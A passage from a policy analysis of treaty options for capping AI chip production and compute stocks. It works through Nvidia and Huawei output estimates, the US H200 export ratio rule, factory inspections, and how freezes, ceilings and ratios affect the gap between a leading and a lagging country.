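| AMD | 226,000 | 0.9 million | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 0.9 million | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 0.5 million | 2.9% |
| Total | 4.5 million | 18 million | |

Output has risen a lot since then. According to Epoch AI, shipments of Google's TPU chips through its partner Broadcom reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 8 million. Measured in H100-equivalents, shipments had doubled in three months, while the number of chips rose by only about 65 per cent, so a cap on the number of chips would have missed part of the increase in computing power. If total output grew 2.5-fold during 2026, in line with the recent trend in chip sales, the five companies' annual rate would be about 45 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

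McGuire expected Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia. In his central case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. In an aggressive case with twice as many chips each year, Huawei still produces only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In the central case, the figure falls to 1 per cent by 2027. Part of the reason is that, according to Huawei's published plans, the chips it intended to release in 2026 would have less processing performance than the 910C it already sold.

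According to the Voronoi figures, Huawei's output was 4.5 per cent of Nvidia's at the end of 2025, close to McGuire's aggressive case and well above his central one. If all the chips were 910Cs, Huawei was shipping them at a rate of about 700,000 a year, not 400,000. McGuire was arguing against looser export controls, and his central estimate for Huawei now looks too low, but the newer figure does not contradict his main claim that Nvidia is far ahead. It also does not test his forecasts for 2026 and 2027, which depend on how quickly Nvidia's chips improve as well as on Huawei's output.

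Comparing chips by peak speed probably overstates Huawei's output. McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek measured the 910C at 60 per cent of an H100's performance, although its specifications suggest nearly 80 per cent. Adjusting for this would reduce Huawei's output to about 3.5 per cent of Nvidia's. But China has other suppliers. Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 AI chips in 2026, though McGuire calculates that the same number in 2025 would have added only 12 per cent to the computing power of Huawei's chips in his aggressive case.

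All these figures are estimates, because chip companies rarely publish exact sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 per cent confidence intervals that mostly extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Its figures are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon. If a treaty capped Nvidia at 12 million H100-equivalents a year, inspectors could not tell from an outside estimate this uncertain whether the company had complied or exceeded the cap by 30 per cent, so they would need the companies' own records.

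### Whose production is it?

A cap on what each country manufactures would treat the United States and China very differently. Huawei can legally make its AI chips only at Chinese factories, so they would count as Chinese production. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design their chips in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. A cap on US manufacturing would therefore miss most of the chips US companies buy, unless TSMC moved much of its production to its US plants.

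A separate quota for Taiwan would account for its output, but China claims Taiwan as part of its territory and would be unlikely to accept it as a separate party. If Taiwan's output counted as Chinese instead, the United States would have to let most of Nvidia's chips count against China's quota. The parties would do better to base the limits on something other than where chips are made.

The parties could limit what each country acquires, meaning the chips it makes and keeps plus those it imports. These chips add to the national stock, so limiting them suits a treaty concerned with the balance between two countries. But this would bring back the problem of smuggling, and the parties would need a rule for chips that their companies buy for data centres abroad. The limit might also do little to slow AI worldwide. If China bought fewer chips from TSMC's customers, TSMC could use the capacity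 for chips that go elsewhere. Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18 per cent of AI compute since 2022, according to Epoch AI's figures, and an agreement between only those two would leave the rest free to buy more.

Another option is to give each supplier a quota. This is practical because there are few suppliers, and auditors could start from their accounts. But the list of suppliers would need regular updates. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first AI chip and a new generation of Google's TPU, and Epoch AI notes that Meta and Microsoft also have their own chip programmes. The treaty would have to specify whether a chip that Google designs, Broadcom sells and TSMC makes counts against Google's quota, Broadcom's or TSMC's. Supplier quotas also don't limit where the chips go, so Nvidia could stay within its quota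 and sell all its chips to US customers.

The parties could instead cap world output and divide it into national shares. Suppose the cap were 18 million H100-equivalents a year and China's share 20 per cent, or 3.6 million. At the end of 2025, Huawei was producing about a seventh of that. China would have to buy most of its share from US designers or leave it unused until its own industry caught up. Its government might not want to buy, since it has restricted imports of Nvidia chips to reduce dependence on US technology. The United States would also have to allow the sales. South Korea and the Netherlands would need to cooperate too, because their companies supply the memory and the lithography machines.

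Of these options, only a cap on world output with shares limits both total growth and its distribution, but it is also the hardest to negotiate. An acquisition limit would be simpler for a treaty that concerned only the balance between the United States and China. Supplier quotas could enforce either arrangement, as long as each sale also counted towards the buyer's national total.

### A working ratio: the H200 rule

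The United States already caps shipments of some AI chips to China as a share of domestic shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, introduced case-by-case review of licence applications that the government had previously presumed it would refuse. It covers chips that were already on sale in the United States and have less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. One condition is that shipments to China and Macau must not exceed 50 per cent of shipments to US customers for use in the United States.

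The rule's introduction expresses the limit in units of product, while its legal text uses total TPP. The two are equivalent for a single product such as the H200, because every unit has the same TPP. The ratio applies to each product separately, so it does not entitle China to half as much total compute as US customers buy. By the time of the rule, most of Nvidia's output was newer Blackwell chips, which China could not buy and which did not count towards the ratio.

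The period is also unusual for a limit on a flow, because the rule adds up all shipments from the product's US launch to the date of the licence application. If US customers had bought a million H200s over two years, China could receive 500,000 at once. Once US buyers moved on to newer chips, China's allowance would stop growing.

McGuire's production figures imply a rough upper limit on the allowance. Nvidia made about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, a fifth of them from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and about half as many AI chips in 2024. Even if all the 2024 chips and all the 2025 Hopper chips had been H200s sold to US customers, China's allowance at the start of 2026 would have been about 1.6 million chips. The true figure must be much lower, since Nvidia also sold H100s and H20s and had customers in many other countries. McGuire's scenario of 3 million H200 exports in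 2026, which he wrote before the rule, would therefore have broken the 50 per cent limit unless US customers bought millions more.

The rule also created a convenient place to count chips. It covers only exports from the United States, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country. The H200s therefore travel from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to the United States, where they incur a 25 per cent tariff, and then to China. A treaty could similarly require chips to pass through a monitored port or warehouse on their way from the factory to the buyer.

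Actual sales have depended at least as much on the Chinese government as on the US limit. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

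Many of the chips have not reached their users. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. It also mentions a July report that Chinese approvals might total fewer than 200,000 and that officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips use up the allowance without giving mainland companies any usable compute. A treaty limit on acquisitions would need to specify whether a chip counts when it leaves the factory, crosses a border or goes into service.

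ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. That is about fifteen times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China in the quarter to October. These weaker cards comply with US export rules and do not count towards the H200 ratio. A ratio that limits the flow of chips needs to cover all chips that can substitute for one another, or buyers will switch to the ones it leaves out.

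### The delay before stocks respond

How quickly a production cap affects the stock of chips depends on how long they last, which is uncertain. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact figure is controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier probably still work. If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by two leading figures at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the lifespan at only a few years in the notes to its draft treaty.

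If each of the 419 interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 training had destroyed one chip, the cluster would have lost about 17 per cent of its chips a year. This is a rough upper limit, and the true rate of permanent loss was probably much lower, because many interruptions had other causes and technicians can repair some faults.

Owners also retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity and space. A production cap would make replacements scarce, so owners would keep old chips longer, repair more of them and use broken ones for parts. Retirement rates from a period of rapid growth are therefore a poor guide to how fast the stock would shrink under a cap.

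The table applies three annual loss rates to a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the amount sold by the end of 2025. A loss rate of 25 per cent corresponds to an average chip life of four years, and 10 per cent to ten years. The middle columns assume that a cap holds output at 18 million a year.

| Share of stock lost each year | Stock after two years of capped output | Long-run stock under the cap | Time for the stock to halve if production stops |
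|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 million | 180 million | 6.6 years |
| 17% | 47 million | 106 million | 3.7 years |
| 25% | 43 million | 72 million | 2.4 years |

Whatever the loss rate, the stock more than doubles within two years of the cap. Chip lifetimes matter much more later on. Even the early figures may be too low, because most of the stock would be new when the cap began. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about 84 per cent of all chips ever sold would date from the two years before the cap, and few of these would be near the end of their lives.

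Chips already in the pipeline would further delay the cap's effect. A cap on dies would not cover those already waiting for memory or packaging, and a cap on finished chips would not cover those already in warehouses, such as the H200s in Hong Kong. Companies could also build up stocks while governments were negotiating. The parties could count these inventories on the first day and deduct them from later allowances, but only if they could find them.

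### Inspecting the factories

A production cap is easier to verify than a limit on existing chips because advanced chip factories are rare and difficult to hide. According to If Anyone Builds It, most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants use. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that covert factories cannot make leading AI chips today, and are unlikely to do so in the next few years, because the necessary plants are too large and complex. A secret factory would be more feasible if less advanced chips became sufficient for dangerous AI, but it would still be larger than the hidden data centres that inspectors would already have to find.

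A known factory that misreports its output is a more immediate concern. The dies that TSMC illicitly made for Huawei show that even the most closely watched manufacturer can supply a forbidden customer in large numbers. A 910C contains two dies, so three million dies are enough for 1.5 million chips, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is twice what Huawei would ship in a year at its late-2025 rate. US rules had already barred TSMC from making these dies, and TSMC had commercial reasons to obey. A state-backed manufacturer in a rival country might cooperate much less.

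Inspectors could begin with the masks, the patterned plates that lithography machines use to print circuits. Each chip design needs its own set, so if inspectors registered the masks and used cameras to record when the plant used each set, they could estimate how many wafers it had printed with AI chips. They would then follow the wafers through cutting, testing and packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that tracks every new chip in this way until it is installed in a monitored data centre, and that halts production at any factory where tracking is impossible.

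A factory could cheat by reporting working dies as defective. Suppose it makes a million dies, of which 800,000 work, but reports that only 750,000 do. The other 50,000 could leave the factory as scrap and end up in undeclared chips. To prevent this, inspectors can watch the testing and have rejected dies destroyed. They can also compare the number of dies with the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An H200 contains six HBM stacks, so 50,000 such chips would need 300,000 stacks, and a gap of that size should show up in the memory makers' records. This comparison works best while a few companies outside China make nearly all HBM. It would be less reliable if China made HBM in large amounts and inspectors could not enter its factories.

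Chinese capacity is growing, though estimates of how fast differ. In McGuire's two scenarios, Huawei makes 2 million or 4 million chips in 2027, five times as many as in 2025 in each scenario. SMIC cannot make chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation, which he attributes to US and allied controls on equipment. If Chinese companies learn to build that equipment themselves, ASML's delivery records will be a less reliable guide to how much China can produce. Inspections in China would then have to cover the makers of lithography machines as well as the chip factories.

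Inspectors also need to tell AI chips from other advanced chips. According to If Anyone Builds It, this is easy at present because AI chips have a great deal of HBM and large circuits for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that dominates AI work. An H200 is easy to tell from a phone processor, but the distinction is less clear for powerful graphics cards, which also multiply matrices but usually have a different kind of memory. If the treaty defined AI chips by their HBM, manufacturers could switch to other memory and accept some loss of speed. The H200 rule avoids this by limiting TPP and total memory bandwidth, whatever the type of memory. But weaker chips, such as the RTX Pro cards, would still not be counted. The treaty could count these at a reduced rate based on their performance, which would bring many gaming and design cards under inspection.

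The parties may find the inspections hard to accept. TSMC's manufacturing methods are among its most valuable secrets, and Chinese inspectors in its factories could learn techniques that SMIC lacks. US inspectors at SMIC would see which foreign machines it had obtained despite export controls. Inspectors would see less of this at the packaging stage than where wafers are printed, which is another reason to count chips at that stage. Staff from neutral countries could also carry out the inspections and report only totals.

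In Koopmanschap and Barten's classification, none of the eight proposals they compare includes both a cap on chip production and inspections of chip factories. The Scher draft and the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues include caps and some form of production tracking. Three others include inspections.

### Stopping production altogether

The parties could stop making AI chips if they could not track new ones reliably. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback in case monitoring or preventing smuggling proves infeasible. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a halt as a last resort, and they consider it feasible because few plants make advanced chips, package them or produce HBM.

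A halt is easier to check than a cap because any new AI chip would be evidence of a violation, so inspectors would not need exact totals. Governments would also not have to calculate H100-equivalents or divide an allowance between countries. But inspectors would still have to visit factories to confirm that each had closed or was making only other kinds of chip. If they could not distinguish AI chips from other advanced chips, the halt would have to cover all advanced chips, including those for phones and ordinary computers. Stopping only HBM production and advanced packaging would be less damaging, but it would not stop the production of graphics cards and other chips that need neither.

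The main drawback, as with a strict stock cap, would be losing the benefits of AI outside dangerous research. On the recent growth trend, halting chip production at the end of 2025 would have left the world with less than 40 per cent of the compute otherwise expected a year later. For this reason, *If Anyone Builds It* recommends letting production continue under monitoring rather than halting it.

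A halt also reduces the existing danger very slowly. As calculated earlier, about 158,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in six months. Starting from 20 million H100-equivalents, natural losses of 25 per cent a year would take 17 years to bring the world's stock down to that level, and losses of 10 per cent would take 46 years. A halt would stop the stock from growing almost at once, but governments would also have to destroy or lock away most existing chips to make such runs impossible within a decade.

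If Anyone Builds It would restrict sales of chip-making equipment between treaty members more strictly than sales of chips, because chips wear out within a few years while a factory can keep making new ones. A country might join, build up its chip industry with equipment from other members and then withdraw. If production were halted, an idle factory with trained staff would pose a similar risk, so the parties would have to decide whether to mothball the plants or dismantle them. Dismantling them would be more secure, but would make it much more expensive to resume production if the treaty ended or the danger passed.

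## Freezes, ceilings and ratios applied to each quantity

A freeze, a ceiling, a fixed ratio or headroom can apply to training runs, to installed compute or to yearly production. The same formula can keep two countries level on one quantity and widen the gap between them on another. The example below uses invented figures to work through all the combinations. Party A, the leader, has 10 million H100-equivalents and adds 6 million a year. Party B, the laggard, has 2 million and adds 1 million a year. At first, the example assumes that chips never wear out and that both parties keep adding at these rates unless a limit stops them.

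A's 5-to-1 lead matches the US advantage over China in AI supercomputing capacity that the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in late 2025. It is smaller than the lead of 9 to 1 or more that Phillips-Robins and Tan consider likely. The steady additions are a simplification, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that compute sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

### Formulas for installed compute

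A stock freeze holds A at 10 million H100-equivalents and B at 2 million, so the ratio stays at 5 to 1 and the gap at 8 million. Both parties must stop expanding on the first day. A gives up 6 million H100-equivalents a year and B only 1 million, but the reductions are similar relative to what each owns, since A would have grown by 60 per cent in the first year and B by 50 per cent.

An equal ceiling of 10 million chips stops A at once and B only after eight years, when the gap has closed. The ceiling does not limit how fast B adds chips, so B could reach it much sooner. If B's additions grew 2.5-fold a year, it would need less than three years. If A's chipmakers sold their entire output to B because customers at home could no longer expand, it would need about fourteen months. The level of the ceiling also matters. At 20 million, A could keep building for 20 months and B for 18 years. At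 5 million, A would have to remove half its chips, while B could still grow for three years.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US research institute, objects to counting and capping altogether, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapons. It adds that China is behind in important areas and so gains if everyone else slows down while China speeds up. The arithmetic supports this second objection under a ceiling, where the leading country stops and the trailing one continues, but not under a stock freeze, where both have to stop.

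Headroom is a compromise between the two. If A stays at 10 million and B may grow to 5 million, B builds for three years. The gap falls from 8 million to 5 million, and the ratio settles at 2 to 1. Negotiators choose that final ratio in advance, and B's rate of building determines only how long it takes to reach it.

In the extreme case, only the leading country accepts a limit. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario in which the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and China threatens war if US development continues. The two countries then agree to slow US development, and because China has little compute, most of the monitoring takes place in the United States. China might also receive the previous generation of US models or a share of the economic gains.

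A fixed ratio of 5 to 1 can mean either of two rules. Under the first, A may hold at most five times as much as B. A year of normal additions would give A 16 million and B 3 million, or 5.3 to 1, so A could add only 5 million. If B added nothing, A could add nothing either. Under the second, B may hold at most a fifth of what A holds. With A at 16 million, B could hold up to 3.2 million, so the rule would constrain neither party in that first year.

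Neither rule limits the total, so stocks of 100 million and 20 million comply as well as stocks of 10 million and 2 million. To stop overall growth, the parties would have to add a ceiling on at least one party's stock, as the naval powers did when they combined ratios with tonnage limits in the 1920s.

Moolenaar's 10-to-1 rule would limit the lagging country's compute to 10 per cent of the leader's. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he proposed counting both the chips China makes and those it buys. In the example, the rule would allow B 1 million H100-equivalents, half of what it has. B's existing stock would become legal after 20 months, when A reached 20 million, and from then on B could add 0.6 million a year instead of 1 million. But the United States controls only its own sales, so if China's own production took it above 10 per cent, refusing export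 licences would not bring the share back down. Moolenaar's later SCALE Act dropped the limit on total compute and tied exports to the performance of the best chips China can make at scale, which is easier to observe than total compute.

Ratios also multiply counting errors. If A may hold five times as much compute as B, and inspectors overcount B's compute by 200,000 H100-equivalents, A may hold an extra million. Phillips-Robins and Tan suggest choosing the ratio according to which mistake would be worse. If the main danger is underestimating China, US officials should set a more cautious ratio and accept some lost sales.

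### Formulas for yearly additions

If A and B freeze their output at current rates and keep all the chips they make, after five years A will have 40 million H100-equivalents and B will have 7 million. The gap will have grown from 8 million to 33 million, and the ratio will have risen from 5 to 1 to 5.7 to 1. The ratio will keep rising towards 6 to 1, the ratio of their yearly additions, as the original stocks become a smaller part of the total. The freeze slows the percentage growth of both stocks. A's stock grows by 60 per cent in the first year but by only 18 per cent in the fifth.

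The result is different if both parties may add up to 6 million a year. A is at this limit from the start, while B must first expand its industry sixfold or import chips. If B reached the limit immediately, A would have 40 million and B 32 million after five years. The ratio would fall to 1.25 to 1, but A would still be 8 million ahead because both had added the same amount.

A ratio between additions falls between these cases. If B may acquire half as many chips each year as A, and does so, it adds 3 million a year and has 17 million after five years. The gap still grows, to 23 million, but B is catching up in relative terms:

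Ratio of stocks after t years = (10 + 6t) ÷ (2 + 3t)

The ratio of A's chip stock to B's starts at 5, falls to 2.4 after five years and to 2.2 after ten, and tends towards 2. Whether this counts as convergence depends on the measure, because A's lead shrinks as a ratio but grows in number of chips.

| Rule | A after five years (millions) | B after five years (millions) | Gap (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
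| Stock freeze | 10 | 2 | 8 | 5.0 to 1 |
| Equal stock ceiling of 10 million | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Stock headroom for B up to 5 million | 10 | 5 | 5 | 2.0 to 1 |
| Output freeze at current rates | 40 | 7 | 33 | 5.7 to 1 |
| B acquires half of A's yearly additions | 40 | 17 | 23 | 2.4 to 1 |

The ratio of stocks drifts towards the ratio of additions much faster in a growing industry. If A's additions rose 2.5-fold a year and B still acquired half as many, the stocks would stand at 68.5 million and 31.25 million after three years. That is 2.2 to 1, a ratio they would take ten years to reach with constant additions. A 2-to-1 ratio of sales would therefore quickly erode a 5-to-1 ratio of stocks that negotiators wanted to preserve. The US rule on H200 sales avoids most of this drift only because it counts each product separately and US purchases of the H200 had already levelled off, as CNAS's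 *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) points out.

The example also assumes that factories can make B's extra chips without making fewer for A. CNAS doubts this for the H200, which uses the same TSMC production lines and packaging as Nvidia's newer chips. If A and B had to split a fixed supply of 7 million a year 2 to 1, A would get about 4.7 million and B 2.3 million. After five years they would have 33 million and 14 million. A's stock would be nearly 7 million smaller than if it kept adding chips at its current rate, even though the ratio sets no limit on A's purchases.

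Governments can also agree on a production limit that takes effect only if output reaches a certain level. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains how Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China agreement, would treat consumer chips. If their production seemed likely to reach about twice the current level, governments might introduce tradable allowances, redesign the chips so they can't be used for AI training, or both. Tradable allowances can fix the total without fixing each party's share. In the example, A could buy any allowance B did not use, and the gap would grow faster than under separate national limits.

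### What changes when chips wear out

If both parties lose a fifth of their stock to retirement each year and output is frozen, A's stock levels off at 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 million and B's at 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 million. Most of the growth happens within five years, by which time A has 23.4 million and B has 4 million. The final gap is 25 million, three times the original, so retirement limits how far an output freeze widens the gap but doesn't stop it from widening.

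Retirement also gradually erases the effect of the original stocks. If B adds half as many chips as A each year, the stocks level off at 30 million for A and 15 million for B, a ratio of 2 to 1, and the ratio is already 2.2 to 1 after five years. If each produced 6 million chips a year, both stocks would level off at 30 million. The gap of 8 million, which would never close if chips lasted forever, would shrink to 2.6 million in five years.

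A stock freeze needs a rule about replacement. If the parties may replace worn-out chips, A can install 2 million new H100-equivalents a year and B 0.4 million. A's factories would run at a third of their capacity, and inspectors would have to check that each new chip replaces an old one. If the parties may not replace worn-out chips, the freeze becomes a gradual phase-out.

A complete halt in production has the same effect. After five years about a third of each stock remains, 3.3 million chips for A and 0.7 million for B. The gap falls by two thirds, but the ratio stays at 5 to 1 as long as both lose chips at the same rate. If B lost only a tenth each year, because it ran its chips more gently or repaired more of them, it would have 1.2 million left and the ratio would fall to 2.8 to 1. A shortage of spare parts could raise the ratio instead, particularly if B's chips came from A's suppliers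 and those suppliers refused to service them.

### Formulas for training runs

Suppose A's largest training run so far took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4, and B's took 10^26. A freeze at each party's own record keeps the ratio between their largest permitted runs at 5 to 1. A common ceiling at A's record stops A from going further and lets B catch up.

The time B would need depends on how fast training runs are growing. According to Epoch AI's figures of 5 November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A 5-to-1 ratio therefore equals about a year of growth. Epoch's summary of its findings gives a 90 per cent interval of four- to sixfold, so the ratio could equal between 11 and 14 months of growth. A 10-to-1 ratio would equal about 17 months at the central rate.

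These conversions would change if growth slowed. Longer training times have contributed about a third of the growth in run size since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If developers didn't use extra chips to compensate, runs would then grow roughly 2.9-fold a year, and a 5-to-1 ratio would correspond to about 18 months of growth. Growth may already be slowing. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed the year-old Grok 4 as the largest known run, although developers may have kept larger ones secret.

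ChinaTalk uses a similar conversion to judge US restrictions on rented compute, by estimating how much later Chinese firms will reach a given level of frontier compute. In its model, the delay at the end of 2028 grows by slightly more than a month for every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the restrictions actually block. ChinaTalk expects the gap in model capabilities to be smaller than the gap in compute, because a follower can distil the leader's models, steal them or avoid the leader's mistakes.

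Under a freeze, B stays a year behind A, since neither may train anything larger than its own record. Under a common ceiling at A's record, the difference in permitted runs disappears after about a year if B can keep growing at the usual rate. If B may only train runs up to half the size of A's record, it would stop after about seven months, at 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

An equal ceiling set below both parties' largest training runs preserves the existing lead in models, much as a freeze would, if the parties can keep using the models they have. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, both parties must immediately stop training at the scale they have reached. The same limit then applies to both parties' new models, but A still has the older one that took five times as much compute. A treaty that also banned the older models would remove this advantage, but A would give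 up more.

A fixed ratio for runs is the least restrictive of the four formulas. If A may use up to five times as much compute as B's largest run, each new record by B raises A's limit, so both parties could keep increasing the size of their runs indefinitely. They would also have to disclose how much compute their largest runs used.

All four formulas allow compute stocks to grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause on capability during which compute keeps doubling every six months. Over two years, the time the follower would need to catch up in secret falls from 12 months to less than 6, although the gap in capability does not change.

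Limits on stocks or production restrict runs only after a delay. A's record run would occupy about 145,000 H100s, or 1.4 per cent of its stock, for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. Under a stock freeze, A could make its runs five times larger every year for more than two and a half years before a 100-day run needed all 10 million H100-equivalents. Under an output freeze, it could keep up that growth for a little over three years. In practice, other users of the chips would object long before then.

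The leading laboratories' compute is growing faster than the world's total because they are taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI points out that once they have most of it, their growth will depend more directly on chip production. A production freeze signed today would therefore allow several more generations of larger models. If it were signed after the laboratories had taken most of the world's compute, it would slow them almost at once.

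### Baselines and the incentive to build before signing

A freeze rewards whoever has built the most by the reference date. If A and B negotiate for a year and then freeze their stocks at the levels on the signing date, A stops at 16 million and B at 3 million. The gap is 13 million instead of 8 million, and every extra month of talks adds more than 400,000 to it. This gives A a reason to negotiate slowly and both parties a reason to buy early.

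*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that states expecting a global ban on advanced AI might stockpile compute beforehand and keep it unmonitored once the restrictions took effect. A declared stockpile is also useful under a freeze because it raises the owner's allowance. Although the incentive is clear, its strength is unknown because Barnett gives no example of a state that has done this.

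Buying chips is faster than putting them to use. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If the baseline includes every chip a party owns, each party can stockpile chips in the final months before signing. If it includes only chips in operation, the parties may rush to connect the chips they have, and the treaty must specify what happens to those still uninstalled. For China, that rule could affect the several hundred thousand H200s stored in Hong Kong.

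An earlier reference date removes the reward for a last-minute rush, but the choice of date affects the parties differently, and each would favour the one that suited it. In the example, A had 4 million H100-equivalents a year ago and B had 1 million. A freeze at those levels would hold the ratio at 4 to 1 and require A to remove 60 per cent of its present stock and B to remove half.

The choice of year matters even more for a production freeze, because output has been growing so quickly. The table assumes that output grows 2.5-fold a year for both parties and that chips do not wear out. The stocks always start from the present 10 million and 2 million:

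| Year whose output becomes the limit | Yearly additions, A and B (millions) | Stocks after five years, A and B (millions) | Gap (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 2.4 and 0.4 | 22 and 4 | 18 |
| This year | 6 and 1 | 40 and 7 | 33 |
| Next year | 15 and 2.5 | 85 and 14.5 | 70.5 |

Moving the base year by one year roughly doubles the final gap. A chip company that expected a freeze would also have reason to run its factories at full capacity in the base year, even if it had to store some of the chips. Basing the limit on average output over several years would weaken this incentive, but in a growing industry it would also set the limit well below current output.

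Training records are the easiest baseline to inflate. Suppose B learns that each party's limit will be the size of its largest run as of a date four months away. B could put half its chips on one run for 100 days and reach about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, seven times A's present record. The model might be poor, because B would have little time to prepare the data or test the design, but B would have secured the larger limit. A could do the same, and announcing the freeze would then cause the runs it was meant to prevent. A common ceiling does not create this incentive, because a party's past runs do not affect its limit.

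The formula also affects how a party would want to misreport its stock. Under a freeze, a party gains by overstating its stock, because it can later acquire real chips to match the false entries. Under a ceiling, it gains by understating its stock. Under a rule that A may hold five times as much as B, B has two reasons to hide chips: it keeps them, and every H100-equivalent missing from its declaration lowers A's allowance by five.

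States would openly leave some chips out of the count. Barnett notes that they may be unwilling to include chips in sensitive military data centres. If B excluded 500,000 H100-equivalents for this reason, a 5-to-1 rule based on its remaining 1.5 million would limit A to 7.5 million, and A would have to remove a quarter of its stock. Under separate ceilings, the same exclusion would only let B hold 500,000 more than its allowance.

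Rented compute can also shift the baseline. ChinaTalk estimates that about a fifth of China's compute supply in November 2026 came from remote access to foreign data centres. If B's 2 million covered only its own territory and a fifth of its total supply was abroad, B would have 2.5 million in use and the true ratio would be 4 to 1. A freeze by territory would not cover the rented half million, so B could rent more.

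### Better chips under a cap that counts units

All the results so far assume that the parties count H100-equivalents. If they count chips instead, the party with better suppliers gains more.

Suppose A has 10 million H100s, B has 2 million, and the treaty freezes those numbers. In the first year A replaces a fifth of its chips with GB300s, each about 3.8 times as fast as an H100. Its stock rises from 10 million to 15.6 million H100-equivalents with the same number of chips. When A has replaced all its H100s, its stock is 38 million H100-equivalents. If B can replace its H100s only with Huawei's 910C, which has about three quarters of an H100's processing performance, its stock shrinks to 1.5 million. A would then have about 25 times as much computing power as B, although inspectors would still count only five times as many chips.

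Chinese production shows how misleading unit counts can be. McGuire, whose estimates of Huawei's output now look low, calculates that even if Huawei increased the number of chips it makes a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's computing power. In his scenarios, most of the gap comes from chip performance. Equal quotas in units would then be far from equal in compute, and B would have a strong case for counting performance.

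A limit on spending has a similar weakness. Epoch AI reports that the performance a dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. If A and B froze their spending on chips instead of their output, A's additions would rise from 6 million H100-equivalents in the first year to almost 30 million in the fifth. A would then have about 88 million, more than twice the 40 million it would have under a freeze measured in H100-equivalents. B's additions would grow at the same rate only if it could buy equally good chips.

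Counting performance prevents most of this growth, but a single measure can still leave out improvements in memory. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster that exceeds either the computing capacity of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Ten H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, would be covered because of their memory, although their arithmetic speed only equals that of ten H100s. A national cap could likewise count each party's chips by whichever measure gives the larger total.

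Such a cap limits computing power, but the number of chips can still fall. A could provide its 10 million H100-equivalents with about 2.6 million GB300s. Inspectors would then have fewer chips to count, but each missing chip would be more serious.

### The twelve combinations

The table below applies each formula to the two parties, with quantities in H100-equivalents or FLOP. It ignores chip retirement and assumes frontier runs grow fivefold a year. "At once" means the limit stops a party's growth on the first day.

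| Quantity and formula | Whom it binds first | What happens to the gap | What it leaves unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs:** freeze at each party's record | Both at once | Largest permitted runs stay at 5 to 1 | Number of runs, inference, stocks and production |
| **Runs:** common ceiling at A's record | A at once, B after about a year | Largest permitted runs become equal | Number of runs, inference, stocks and production |
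| **Runs:** A may use five times B's record | A at once | Ratio stays at or below 5 to 1 | Size of runs, if both grow together, as well as stocks and production |
| **Runs:** headroom for B to half of A's record | A at once, B after about seven months | Ratio falls to 2 to 1 | Number of runs, inference, stocks and production |
| **Stock:** freeze | Both at once | Stays at 8 million, or 5 to 1 | What the chips do, and chips made for export |
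| **Stock:** equal ceiling of 10 million | A at once, B after eight years | Closes | What the chips do, and how fast B builds |
| **Stock:** A may hold five times B's total | A in the first year | Ratio stays at or below 5 to 1, but the gap can grow | Both totals, if they grow together |
| **Stock:** headroom for B to 5 million | A at once, B after three years | Falls to 5 million, or 2 to 1 | What the chips do, and how fast B builds |
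| **Production:** freeze at current rates | Both at once | Grows to 33 million in five years | Stocks, until retirements equal additions |
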